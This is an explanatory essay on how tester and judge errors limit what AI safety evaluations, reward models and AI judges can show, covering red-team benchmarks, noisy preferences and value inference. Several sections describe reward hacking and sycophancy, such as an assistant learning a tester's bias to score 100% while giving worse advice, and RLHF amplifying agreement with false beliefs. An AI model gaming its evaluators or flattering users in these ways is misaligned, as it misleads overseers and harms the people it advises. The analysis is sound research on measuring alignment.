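If the tester approves a fifth of the dangerous replies by mistake, they notice failures at a rate of only 0.8r, and the limit rises from 1% to 1% / 0.8 = 1.25%. If they miss half, it rises to 2%. If they always approve one kind of failure, the divisor for that kind is zero and the test sets no limit on it, so the assistant could fail in this way in every reply and still get a clean record.

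*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real case of this in a system that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them, such as mishandling a customer's order confirmation. The check responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. An AI judge often noted such defects in its comments, but the check did not use those comments. No statistical correction could have recovered the defects from a count of zero. A form with questions only about tone would similarly fail to record the dangerous advice, even if every tester noticed it.

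The rule of three also requires independent cases. If the company's 300 cases are 30 stories, each reworded ten times, the assistant will probably handle all the versions of a story alike. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* (Stevenson, 2021) gives a formula for animals from the same herd that also applies here. The effective number of cases is the actual number divided by 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With b = 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the 300 cases count as about 107 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 2.8% before any allowance for the tester's mistakes.

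### How much a clean record is worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to public safety benchmarks and concludes that many are good enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. One widely used set, AdvBench, has 520 harmful requests. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model gives a harmful answer to 1% of such requests or only 0.5%. A run of all 520 with no harmful answers multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 0.07, which is strong evidence against it. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result multiplies the odds by 0.77, which hardly changes them.

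Kaur argues that, for the rarest harms, developers should look for tests that separate safe models from unsafe ones more sharply instead of asking for larger benchmarks. Suppose a skilled attacker can extract a harmful answer from an unsafe model 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. If the attacker tries once and fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful answers. If the attacker succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, a failed attack gives no evidence about which kind the model is.

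These calculations apply to the harm rate under a given scoring rule, so they include the tester's errors. A stricter tester who also rejects borderline answers will record more failures, and the company will need fewer cases to set a useful limit on their rate. But that limit will cover everything this tester rejects, including many answers the company may not consider dangerous.

### Why a zero-failure rule needs almost no false fails

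For serious failures, a company may decide that a single rejection means the assistant fails. This rule works only if the tester almost never rejects an acceptable reply. With a false-fail rate f, a flawless assistant passes a 300-case test with probability (1 − f)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when f is 1%. To raise that probability to 95%, the tester must wrongly reject no more than about one acceptable reply in 5,850.

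Public health officials face this problem when they try to show that a disease has been eliminated from a region. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* (Handali and Pawitan, 2012) considers a blood test for tapeworm infection that gives false positives in 4% of uninfected people. Among 500 people in a region with no infection, about 20 will test positive. A rule that allowed no positives would declare the region free of infection about once in 700 million attempts.

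To be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of people are infected, officials should therefore require fewer than 15 positives among the 500. But since the test produces about 20 false positives on average, a region with no infection has only a 15% chance of meeting the requirement. Officials would have to test about 5,000 people to raise that chance to 80%. The company would have the same problem if a tester wrongly rejected 4% of acceptable replies.

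Vets who certify herds as free of infection often assume that their surveillance produces no false positives. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches*, explain that this is reasonable because vets investigate every positive result until they confirm it or show it to be false. They warn that the assumption may fail without follow-up tests.

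The company could likewise have someone review each rejection and count it only if the reviewer agrees. Suppose the tester and the reviewer each wrongly reject 1% of acceptable replies and wrongly approve 20% of dangerous ones, with independent errors. A flawless assistant's chance of a clean record over 300 cases rises from 5% to 97%. However, a dangerous reply now has two chances of approval, so the combined false-pass rate is 36%, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1.25% to about 1.6%. This weakens the result only modestly if the reviewer is impartial. A reviewer who wants the assistant to pass could find a reason to overturn every rejection, and the record would be clean whatever the assistant did. The vets have an advantage because they can follow up a doubtful blood test with a better test, while a reviewer of family advice can only offer another opinion.

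### Spearman's formula for ratings

When the tester gives scores from 0 to 10, there is no single error rate, and researchers usually report a correlation instead. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 that random error lowers correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rx × Ry)

Here Rx and Ry are the reliabilities of the two measurements. A measurement's reliability is the correlation between two independent attempts at it, if the random error is about the same size each time. The weakening is called attenuation.

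Suppose a program scores the assistant's replies, and the company checks its scores against the tester's ratings. The program always gives the same reply the same score, so its reliability is 1. If the tester's ratings on two occasions correlate at 0.64, then even if the program matched the tester's underlying opinions perfectly, its scores would correlate at only √0.64 = 0.80 with one set of ratings. An observed correlation of 0.72 would therefore correspond to a correlation of 0.72/0.80 = 0.90 with the underlying opinions.

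The two annotators' scores for the Estonian texts correlated with their own earlier scores at 0.58 for one annotator and 0.42 for the other. If their views hadn't changed, the highest expected correlation between any program's scores and one round of theirs would be 0.76 for the first annotator and 0.65 for the second.

Spearman's formula, like repeat agreement, does not account for consistent bias. It assumes that errors are random and unrelated to one another, so it removes only random error. If the tester always takes two points off for bluntness, those deductions are perfectly reliable and count as part of the tester's true opinion. The corrected correlation then measures agreement with the tester's stable ratings, including their bias.

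### Measured agreement and actual alignment

A tester's errors in judgement change an assistant's score without changing its alignment. A flawless assistant that scores 80% is still flawless. A low pass rate from an unreliable tester is therefore weak evidence against the assistant. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that approves 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. Its scores are too high for any system that is right less than 75% of the time, and too low for any system that is right more often.

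A system can match a tester's verdicts more often than the tester repeats them. A tester with an independent error rate of 0.20 repeats their own verdict 68% of the time, but a system that always gave the answer the tester's values support would match their verdicts 80% of the time.

Errors in judgement still limit what the company can certify. If the corrected range is 0.93 to 1.00, the assistant may well be flawless, but the company can justify claiming only 0.93.

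The measured score can also be too high. When errors are random, a tester with an error rate of 0.20 will approve about 80% of a flawless assistant's replies, and no assistant can expect to do better. When errors follow a pattern, an assistant can score higher by avoiding whatever the tester wrongly rejects. Suppose Ruth's values call for bluntness in 40 of the 200 family conflicts, but she always rejects blunt replies. One assistant is blunt in all 40 and handles the rest well, so it scores 80% even though every reply is acceptable by her values. Another softens those 40 replies until they leave out what the person needs to hear. Ruth approves them all, and it scores 100% although a fifth of its advice is bad. A company that chose between them by pass rate would pick the worse one, and a system trained on Ruth's verdicts might learn to soften its replies in the same way.

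### Close cases and clear violations

Testers are less consistent on hard cases, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, but the calculations so far mostly treat a tester as equally likely to err on every reply.

This makes an average error rate misleading. Suppose 160 of the 200 replies are clear cases, which the tester misjudges 1% of the time, and the other 40 are close calls, which they misjudge 40% of the time. The average error rate is then 8.8%. Eight of the clear cases are serious violations, such as a reply that mocks the woman for being upset.

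*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the standard formula for the predictive value of a test result, which here means the share of rejections that are correct. The tester can expect to reject 7.9 of the eight violations and 1.5 of the 152 acceptable clear cases, so about 84% of these rejections are correct. If the tester erred at the average rate of 8.8% on every reply, they would reject 7.3 violations and 13.4 acceptable replies, and only 35% of the rejections would be correct. So a tester who is very bad at close calls may still detect serious violations well.

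The company should therefore report clear and close cases separately. On the clear cases the expected pass rate is 94.1%. If the company knows only that e is below 0.02, the true share lies between 94% and 96%. On the close cases, suppose the pass rate is 55% and the company knows that e is between 0.30 and 0.45. The true share could then be anywhere from 63% to 100%, so the company can say very little about them.

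To do this fairly, the company has to sort the cases before it sees the verdicts it will count. Otherwise it could label every inconvenient rejection a close call. Keswani and colleagues used a suitable method in their study of choices between kidney patients. They used one set of comparisons to estimate how much weight each participant gave to each detail about the patients, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were in each comparison of a separate set. The smaller the gap, the harder they expected the choice to be. The company could estimate in the same way how much weight a tester gives to candour and kindness, then treat a reply as a clear case if those weights place it far from the line between acceptable and unacceptable.

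A constant bias would distort the sorting too. Weights estimated from Ruth's verdicts would include her dislike of bluntness, so a blunt reply that is very good by her values could end up among the clear violations. Also, not every serious failure is a clear case in this sense. An assistant might warmly encourage the woman to bring every family decision to it instead of to her friends. If Ruth cares about people's independence, that reply goes badly against her values, but she might approve it every time she saw it because it is kind and pleasant to read.

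## Reward models and AI judges in place of the tester

Ruth can mark a few hundred replies in a day, but a developer training an assistant needs a score for every reply the assistant tries out. Developers therefore collect verdicts once and fit a reward model to them, and the model scores new replies in Ruth's place. To test the finished assistant, many use an AI judge, a language model instructed to give verdicts. The meaning of a pass then depends on which of the testers' faults these substitutes reproduce and whether they add their own.

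### Fitting scores to choices

A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to produce a single number instead of text. It reads a message and a reply and gives the reply a score. During training it sees pairs of replies along with the tester's choices. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a predicted chance of each choice, and each verdict adds a penalty:

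penalty = −ln(predicted chance of the reply the tester chose)

If the model gives reply A an 80% chance of being chosen, the penalty is 0.22 when the tester chooses A and 1.61 when the tester chooses B. Training raises the score of the chosen reply and lowers the other, with larger adjustments when the model gave the chosen reply a lower chance. If the tester chose A in 80 of 100 comparisons, the adjustments cancel out when the model gives A an 80% chance, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39 between the two scores.

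The model can also score replies that nobody has judged, because it relies on features they share with judged replies. If testers tend to choose replies that point out the user's own part in a quarrel, the model gives all such replies higher scores. Faults in the testers' verdicts also carry over to the scores of similar replies.

### Random flips

Suppose slips reverse a fifth of the verdicts at random, regardless of what the replies contain. If the tester would choose A with probability p, the recorded share of verdicts for A is 0.20 + 0.60p, by the same arithmetic as for pass rates.

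| Share choosing A without flips | True gap | Recorded share | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 79.9% | 1.38 |

The better reply still wins every comparison, so the flips mostly shrink the gaps. A developer can partly make up for this by training harder, but large gaps shrink more than small ones. A cruel reply that was three times as far below reply A as a clumsy one now looks only 1.3 times as far below it.

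If the developer knows the flip rate ε, they can correct for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual penalty with

((1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded choice − ε × penalty for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2ε)

On average this equals the penalty the developer would have calculated without flips. For the pair with a recorded share of 68%, it restores a share of (0.68 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 80%, as the Rogan-Gladen correction would. The DPO in the title stands for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The correction also works for reward models.

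The researchers tested the correction on 10,000 pairs of film reviews, with a positive-sentiment detector as the true reward. They flipped 40% of the preferences. A system trained through an ordinary reward model earned an average reward of 0.99 with clean data and 0.78 with flipped data. The correction raised the average with flipped data to 0.94.

The method assumes that the flip rate is known, below one half, and the same for every pair. The researchers knew the rate because they had flipped the preferences themselves, and they had already removed pairs with nearly equal rewards. The guarantee about the trained system's performance also requires the original model's replies to cover the relevant features well. Even when these conditions hold, a flip rate of 40% multiplies the data needed by 25, just as it does for pass rates.

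Real testers make more mistakes on close calls, so the flip rate isn't constant, as the correction assumes. If a clear pair has no flips and testers prefer one response 90% of the time, correcting for a flip rate of 0.20 raises that share to an impossible 117%, and training would push the two scores apart without limit. Later methods require less exact knowledge of the flip rate. For example, *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) builds uncertainty about the preferences themselves into training.

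None of this would help with Ruth. Her dislike of bluntness never varies, so her verdicts contain no flips to correct.

### A liking for length or flattery

Suppose the testers' values put a short reply 0.5 points above a long one, but when they choose, they are impressed by length and give the long reply an extra point. They will pick the long reply 62% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best by scoring the long reply 0.5 points higher, and more verdicts make that estimate more precise without correcting it. The model has no way to record that the extra point was a mistake, so it scores length as something the testers value.

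It might be right to do so, since some people do want detailed answers, perhaps including the PRISM participants who rewarded length.

Flattery is easier to study because some beliefs are plainly false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define a sycophantic failure as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They prove a formula for how training changes its frequency. Write r for a reply's score and β for how hard training pushes towards high scores. The odds that the assistant agrees with the user are multiplied by

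(average of exp(βr) over agreeing replies) / (average of exp(βr) over correcting replies)

Suppose the assistant agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training, and every agreeing reply scores 1 point more than every correcting one. With β at 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.4, so the assistant then agrees 76% of the time. If it had agreed only 1% of the time before training, it would agree 7% of the time afterward.

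A reward model can score corrections higher on average and still train an assistant to flatter. Suppose all correcting replies score 1, while 90% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Agreeing replies then average only 0.5. Light training, with β at 0.1, reduces agreement from 30% to 29%. Stronger training, with β at 1, raises it to 71% because it makes the few high-scoring agreeing replies much more common. A developer who checked only the average scores, or tested only after light training, would miss this increase.

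Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and that training shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. Their remedy is to penalise agreement just enough to keep sycophancy from rising, which requires somebody to identify the messages in which the user is wrong. A fact-checker can do that for a claim about vaccines, but deciding whether the woman is wrong to think her brother deserves to be snubbed would take the kind of judgement that the company was trying to learn from its testers.

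### Verdicts with no preference behind them

If a tester has no view about two replies and tosses a coin, each reply wins half the time and the best fit gives them equal scores. If coin tosses decided 40% of the verdicts on every pair, the effect would be the same as a flip rate of 20%, because half of the tosses would pick the reply the tester would otherwise have chosen.

People without a settled preference often construct one from whatever stands out, such as length or a tidy list, and seldom choose at random. A slight liking for length can then have a large effect, because no other preference opposes it. Suppose it adds 0.4 points to the longer reply. A tester who already prefers that reply by 3 points will choose it 97% of the time instead of 95%, while a tester with no other preference will choose it 60% of the time instead of 50%. A dataset full of unsettled cases can therefore teach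 a reward model a lot about length and little about how to weigh candour against kindness.

### When the score rises and quality falls

Training an assistant on a reward model favours replies with high scores, including replies whose scores are too high. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how much harm this does. Because human judgements were too expensive, the researchers used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many replies and keeping the highest-scoring one.

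At first both scores rose. With more optimisation the smaller model's score kept rising while the true score peaked and fell. When the system picked the best of n replies, the true gain followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen replies had moved from the system's original behaviour, and α and β are constants fitted to the data (this β is unrelated to the one for training pressure). The gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers derived the curve from runs with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

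The simulated human in this experiment always chose the reply with the higher true score. The decline therefore came entirely from what the smaller models had failed to learn, and perfectly consistent testers would not prevent it.

Independent random error in the scores could not have caused the decline on its own, at least if quality and error both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that such error only makes the gains smaller than they look. If the error has a third of the variance of true quality, a reply that scores 4 points above average is about 3 points above average in true quality, so a higher score still means a better reply. For quality to fall as the score rises, the errors must follow some pattern that optimisation can exploit.

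*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains how the peak depends on the amount of data. It proves in a simplified model that the possible gain grows at most with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root only from 2.5 to 3.6. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the simulated human matched the prediction closely.

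The researchers also repeated the experiment with noisy verdicts, 33.6% of which were wrong. The same trend held, although the fit was a little looser. This supports the view that random error slows learning without changing what the model learns. But the errors came from the Bradley-Terry model, so they fell mostly on close pairs and had no bias towards length, flattery or anything else. The researchers haven't yet tested human preferences.

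### Low error on average

A reward model can be almost perfect on the data a developer checks and still ruin the system it is used to train. Suppose one in every 1,000 of the assistant's replies urges the user to cut off their whole family, and the reward model gives these replies its highest score but ranks all others correctly. It will be right on at least 99.8% of randomly chosen pairs.

If the assistant generates ten replies and sends the one with the highest score, it sends a terrible reply about 1% of the time. With 1,000 replies, it does so 63% of the time, and with 5,000, more than 99% of the time. The reward model's average error on the original replies is the same in all three cases.

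Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). A low enough average error guarantees low regret, which means the trained system falls little short of the best possible one. But for any fixed error above zero, some sets of training data allow a reward model to achieve that error while a system optimised against the model has high regret. Penalising the system for moving away from its original behaviour doesn't remove the problem in general. Aouad and colleagues cite a related result that a pessimistic method, which gives less credit where the data are thin, can succeed where training on the plainly fitted reward fails, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour.

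### What reward model benchmarks measure

Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it picks the reply a benchmark's makers marked as better. On RewardBench, a widely used example, the models listed in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) average between 87% and 94%. The best scores 93.6% overall and 89.7% on the harder chat questions.

These figures are weak evidence of how well a model judges personal preferences. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether models can pick the reply that suits a particular person, and even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scores below 76% in every domain. InternLM's 20-billion-parameter reward model, which appears in both sets of results, averages 90.2% on RewardBench but only 63% to 67% on the personal benchmark, where the 7-billion-parameter version does better. The benchmarks also differ in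 other ways, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of personal values alone. But it does show that a model can score above 90% on RewardBench and still be poor at judging what an individual wants.

Newer benchmarks address some known faults. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes one that tests whether a model can still identify the better reply when length, formatting and style favor the worse one. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 cases. Most offer one good reply and three worse ones, but a separate group covers ties, which have no single best answer. Such cases are easily lost. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves them out because they don't fit its set-up, leaving 1,763 cases.

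Some of a reward model's faults come from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studies reward models based on two families of language model, Gemma 2 and Llama 3. If reward models inherit value biases, careful testers could give fair verdicts and still end up with a biased reward model. Two reward models from the same family may also agree because they share a bias.

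### AI judges on repeated runs

A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so an AI judge can reach different verdicts on the same case. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested three judges by giving each the same cases three times with the same instructions. It measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, for which 0.8 is a common standard of good agreement.

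| Judge | Is this summary factually consistent? | Which chatbot did better? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons. The judges are open models from 2024 and 2025, well behind today's best, and the newer ones were more consistent. Consistency also depends on the task. When Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (*Beyond correlation*, 2024) ran Claude 3 Sonnet 20 times on whether one sentence follows from another, its self-agreement was about 0.96.

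Developers can make a judge perfectly consistent by switching off its random choice of words, but on the factual summaries this slightly lowered accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.8% in an average single run, 69.3% without randomness, and 72.3% when Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority of three runs. A company that reports only its judge's consistency could therefore choose the less accurate method.

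### Judges look best where people disagree

Developers often validate an AI judge by checking that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. Elangovan and colleagues show that this check can be misleading. They used a dataset in which five people had labelled each pair of sentences, and they grouped the pairs by how many of the five agreed.

| Cases | Agreement among people | Agreement between judge and human majority |
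|---|---|---|
| All | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed (58%) | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agreed (25%) | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer agreed (16%) | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge looks as good as a person overall because it appears better than people on disputed cases, which offsets its worse performance on undisputed ones. When the panel was unanimous, the judge contradicted it 11% of the time. The judge was highly consistent in every group, so it would make most of these mistakes again if the test were repeated.

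Disputed cases can make a judge look better than it is. With enough of them, even a coin toss can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If one person approves a reply and another rejects it, their agreement on that reply is 0%. A coin toss always matches one of them, so its average agreement with the two is 50%.

The comparison on undisputed cases is somewhat unfair to the judge. People score 1.00 on these cases only because the researchers selected ones on which all five people had agreed, and a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed too. Still, a company should report the judge's agreement on undisputed and disputed cases separately, as it should report a human tester's agreement on clear and close cases.

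### Ranking systems without trusted labels

A company may only need to know whether its new assistant is better than the old one, not how good it is. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, prove when an AI judge can establish this without correct labels to check it against. A judge that gives each reply a yes or no must approve good replies more often than bad ones, and its error rates must be the same for every system. The system with more approvals is then better, even if nobody knows by how much.

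The same conditions are not enough when the judge can give three or more different scores. Suppose a judge marks 100 replies from each of two assistants as poor (1), fair (2) or good (3).

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant X, as judged | 20 | 60 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Assistant Y, as judged | 30 | 35 | 35 | 2.05 |
| X, if the judge calls half of all poor replies fair | 40 | 40 | 20 | 1.80 |
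| Y, if the judge calls half of all poor replies fair | 60 | 5 | 35 | 1.75 |

Y is better if the judge is accurate, and X is better if the judge is lenient towards poor replies. The judge's scores are the same in both cases, so even a million more replies with scores in the same proportions would not show which is better. Vossler and colleagues suggest stating the assumptions made about the judge and checking how the ranking changes under different ones.

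The positive result for yes-or-no verdicts doesn't help much with family advice, because a judge biased against bluntness has different error rates for a candid assistant and a kind one.

### A fault shared by training and testing

In the 40 family conflicts described earlier, Ruth's values call for bluntness but she always rejects it. Suppose the assistant is blunt in 20 of them, gives an inadequate soft reply in the other 20, and handles the remaining 160 conflicts well. The company then trains it on a reward model fitted to Ruth's choices, and it learns to be soft in all 40.

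The company then has Ruth test the assistant before and after training. For comparison, a second tester shares Ruth's values and has no bias against bluntness, but misjudges a random 10% of replies.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies acceptable by Ruth's values | 180 (90%) | 160 (80%) |
| Replies Ruth approves | 180 (90%) | 200 (100%) |
| Replies the second tester approves, on average | 164 (82%) | 148 (74%) |

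The assistant has gone from just passing Ruth's test to a perfect score because it has learned her fault, although twice as many of its replies are now bad. The second tester repeats their own verdicts only 82% of the time, compared with 100% for Ruth, but their verdicts move in the right direction. On 200 messages, a fall of 8 points could just about be chance, so the company would need a larger test to be sure of it.

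The usual precautions don't catch this. The company can test on new messages, but Ruth will judge those the same way. It can test the reward model on choices of hers that were set aside, and the model will predict them very well. It can replace her with an AI judge, but if it picked the judge for its agreement with Ruth, the judge will approve the soft replies too. These checks can show that the assistant has learned a general pattern in Ruth's verdicts, but not whether the pattern is one of her values.

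Models can share mistakes, just as testers on a panel can. When a developer uses an earlier model to judge a newer one, as in Anthropic's automated audits, the judge could miss any fault that both models acquired from similar training. This is one reason to have people read some of the transcripts too.

### Does averaging many people solve the problem?

Defenders of reward models can reply that Ruth is the wrong comparison, because a model fitted to thousands of people should be steadier than any one of them, as their independent errors cancel. If most people share Ruth's values and few share her wince, the model may represent her values better than she does.

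Averaging several people's ratings does reduce random error, and the benefit can be large. In a set of 1,600 news summaries analysed in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026), one crowdworker's coherence ratings had a reliability of about 0.49, compared with 0.83 for the average of five.

The same data also show that averaging can make each group's ratings reliable without making the groups agree. Three experts rated the same summaries, and their average was about as reliable as the crowdworkers', at 0.79, but the two averages were almost unrelated. An AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, and a judge 64 times larger than the smallest one was no better at predicting them. The experts' ratings distinguished between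 the systems that wrote the summaries, but the crowdworkers' ratings depended mostly on which article was summarized.

Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. The experts also followed a different procedure from the other groups, seeing one another's first scores before giving their final ones. But a company that hired only one group would have found its average consistent and had no sign that another group's average would differ.

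Errors that people share don't cancel either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stressful working conditions might shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, perhaps towards warm and reassuring replies. They propose ways to test this but have not yet measured such an effect. If it exists and produces a correlation of even 0.05 between raters' errors, averaging 1,000 raters would reduce random variation only about as much as averaging 20 independent ones.

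A small shared lean may do little harm when a company only uses the average to measure an assistant, but training on the average is riskier. Suppose averaging has removed nearly all the random error and left a lean of 0.2 points towards agreeing with the user. The scores look clean and consistent, so the developer trains five times as hard, with β at 10 instead of 2. By Shapira and colleagues' formula, an assistant that agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time would now do so 76% of the time, the same rate as with a lean of 1 point and β at 2.

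## Whether inconsistent verdicts reveal the tester's values

A reward model fitted to Ruth's verdicts treats her dislike of bluntness as one of her values, and more verdicts only increase its confidence in this. A better method might still separate her values from her errors using the same verdicts. The third step of the argument for a ceiling is that no method can do this completely.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves a strong version of that step. It describes a person by a reward function, which scores what the person does, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, haste and bias. An observer sees only the behaviour. Even if the observer knew what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function would fit, because a planner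 can ignore the reward function and produce the same behaviour.

### Three testers with one set of choices

Karim scores a reply by adding its points for candour to twice its points for kindness. In the wedding case, reply A (9 for candour, 3 for kindness) gets 15 and reply B (6 for each) gets 18, so he picks B. Ruth doubles candour instead, so A gets 21 and B gets 18. But suppose her wince lowers each reply's score by its candour minus its kindness. Then A drops to 15, B stays at 18, and she picks B too.

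A third tester, Lena, has exactly the opposite values to Karim and always picks the reply she values least.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Method of choosing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim | 15 | 18 | Picks the higher value | B |
| Ruth | 21 | 18 | Adjusts for the wince, then picks the higher score | B |
| Lena | −15 | −18 | Picks the lower value | B |

Ruth's adjusted score matches Karim's for every possible reply, not just these two. If a reply has c points for candour and k for kindness, Ruth's adjusted score is 2c + k − (c − k) = c + 2k, which is Karim's score. If all three also made random errors of the Bradley-Terry kind, each would pick B about 95% of the time, even though B is the better reply only by Karim's own values.

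Lena seems absurd, but her choices don't rule her out. People dismiss her because they already assume that others mostly choose what they want.

When testers choose well by their own values, new environments can reveal weights that one environment leaves hidden. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this remedy can fail when the testers' errors are also unknown, since Ruth would wince in every new environment too. They also use an earlier theorem to show how large the loss from this uncertainty can be. Whatever a system does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst loss possible for any system, and the person's behaviour rules out no reward function.

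### Why the simpler explanation can be wrong

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Lena's description is Karim's with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer. Some empty explanations are among the shortest. In one, the person has no values and the planner simply produces their behaviour. In another, the person is perfectly rational and the reward function awards a point for whatever they do.

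Preferring the simpler explanation also fails in a more ordinary way in the example. Karim's description needs only a set of weights, while Ruth's must also include her wince. If Ruth filled in the form, anyone applying Occam's razor would wrongly attribute it to someone like Karim.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that an accurate description of a real person would be much longer than the empty ones, because it has to include the size of every bias. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent a language in which the right description is the shortest. That would help the company little, because it would need to know the right description before it could choose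 the language.

None of this would matter if the company only wanted to predict the next form. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes a similar point about scientific theories. If two theories always make the same predictions, no data can separate them, but either works for prediction. But a certificate of good advice depends on whether reply A or reply B better serves the tester's values.

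### What the usual assumptions take for granted

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which values are plausible or what counts as a sensible choice, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them. They do not conclude that values are unknowable. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), economists and machine-learning researchers add different assumptions because their fields have different goals. The paper also cites work showing that some predictions about new conditions hold even when the data don't fully determine preferences.

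The most common assumption is that errors are random and become rarer as the gap in value grows. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, they can generally work out only the learner's preferred action in each situation. If they also assume that errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, a precise form of this assumption, they can estimate the whole reward function. But the learner would need to know the exact value of every action to make errors in exactly those proportions, and real people don't know this.

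Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, replaces this with a weaker assumption that allows attention to vary:

log odds of choosing A = lean + attention × (value of A − value of B)

A reply's value here is the value the tester would assign it after taking in everything relevant. Lean is the effect of influences such as the order of the replies or a liking for a familiar format. If testers split evenly between two replies, the replies may be equally good, or one may have a serious fault that few testers noticed. Xing proves that no number of comparisons can separate value, attention and lean without some further restriction on them.

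Varying attention can also cause a model to rank replies wrongly even when most testers are right about every pair. In an example adapted from Xing, three replies are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. The fault in the worst reply is obvious next to the middle one but easy to miss next to the best. Testers prefer the middle reply to the worst 88% of the time but prefer the best reply to each of the others only 60% of the time. The best reply therefore wins 60% of its comparisons on average and the middle one wins 64%, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks the middle one first.

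Xing looked for circular preferences in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous AI models. They accounted for 4.2% of the variation, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance. The difference is probably real, but Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and on different prompts could also produce it.

### Psychology, reasons and trusted choices

A form leaves out evidence that psychologists use, such as how long the tester took to decide. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the fact that choosing B more often than A doesn't prove that someone prefers B. Suppose B seems better to a tester by 1 point on 60 days out of 100, and A seems better by 3 points on the other 40. The tester picks B more often, although A is ahead by 0.6 points on average.

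People usually decide faster when the options differ more, so this tester's choices of A should be quick. For the reverse pattern, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the tester chooses B at least as often as A within every time limit (one second, two seconds, and so on), then B's average value is at least as high as A's, whatever the shape of the random variation.

The proof assumes that easier choices are faster, which psychologists have confirmed in many settings. It also treats the average as the tester's true preference. Ruth's wince shifts every judgement of a blunt reply in the same direction, so it becomes part of the average. Lena might take as long as Karim over every pair. Response times can therefore correct a mistaken assumption about random error, but they can't distinguish these three testers.

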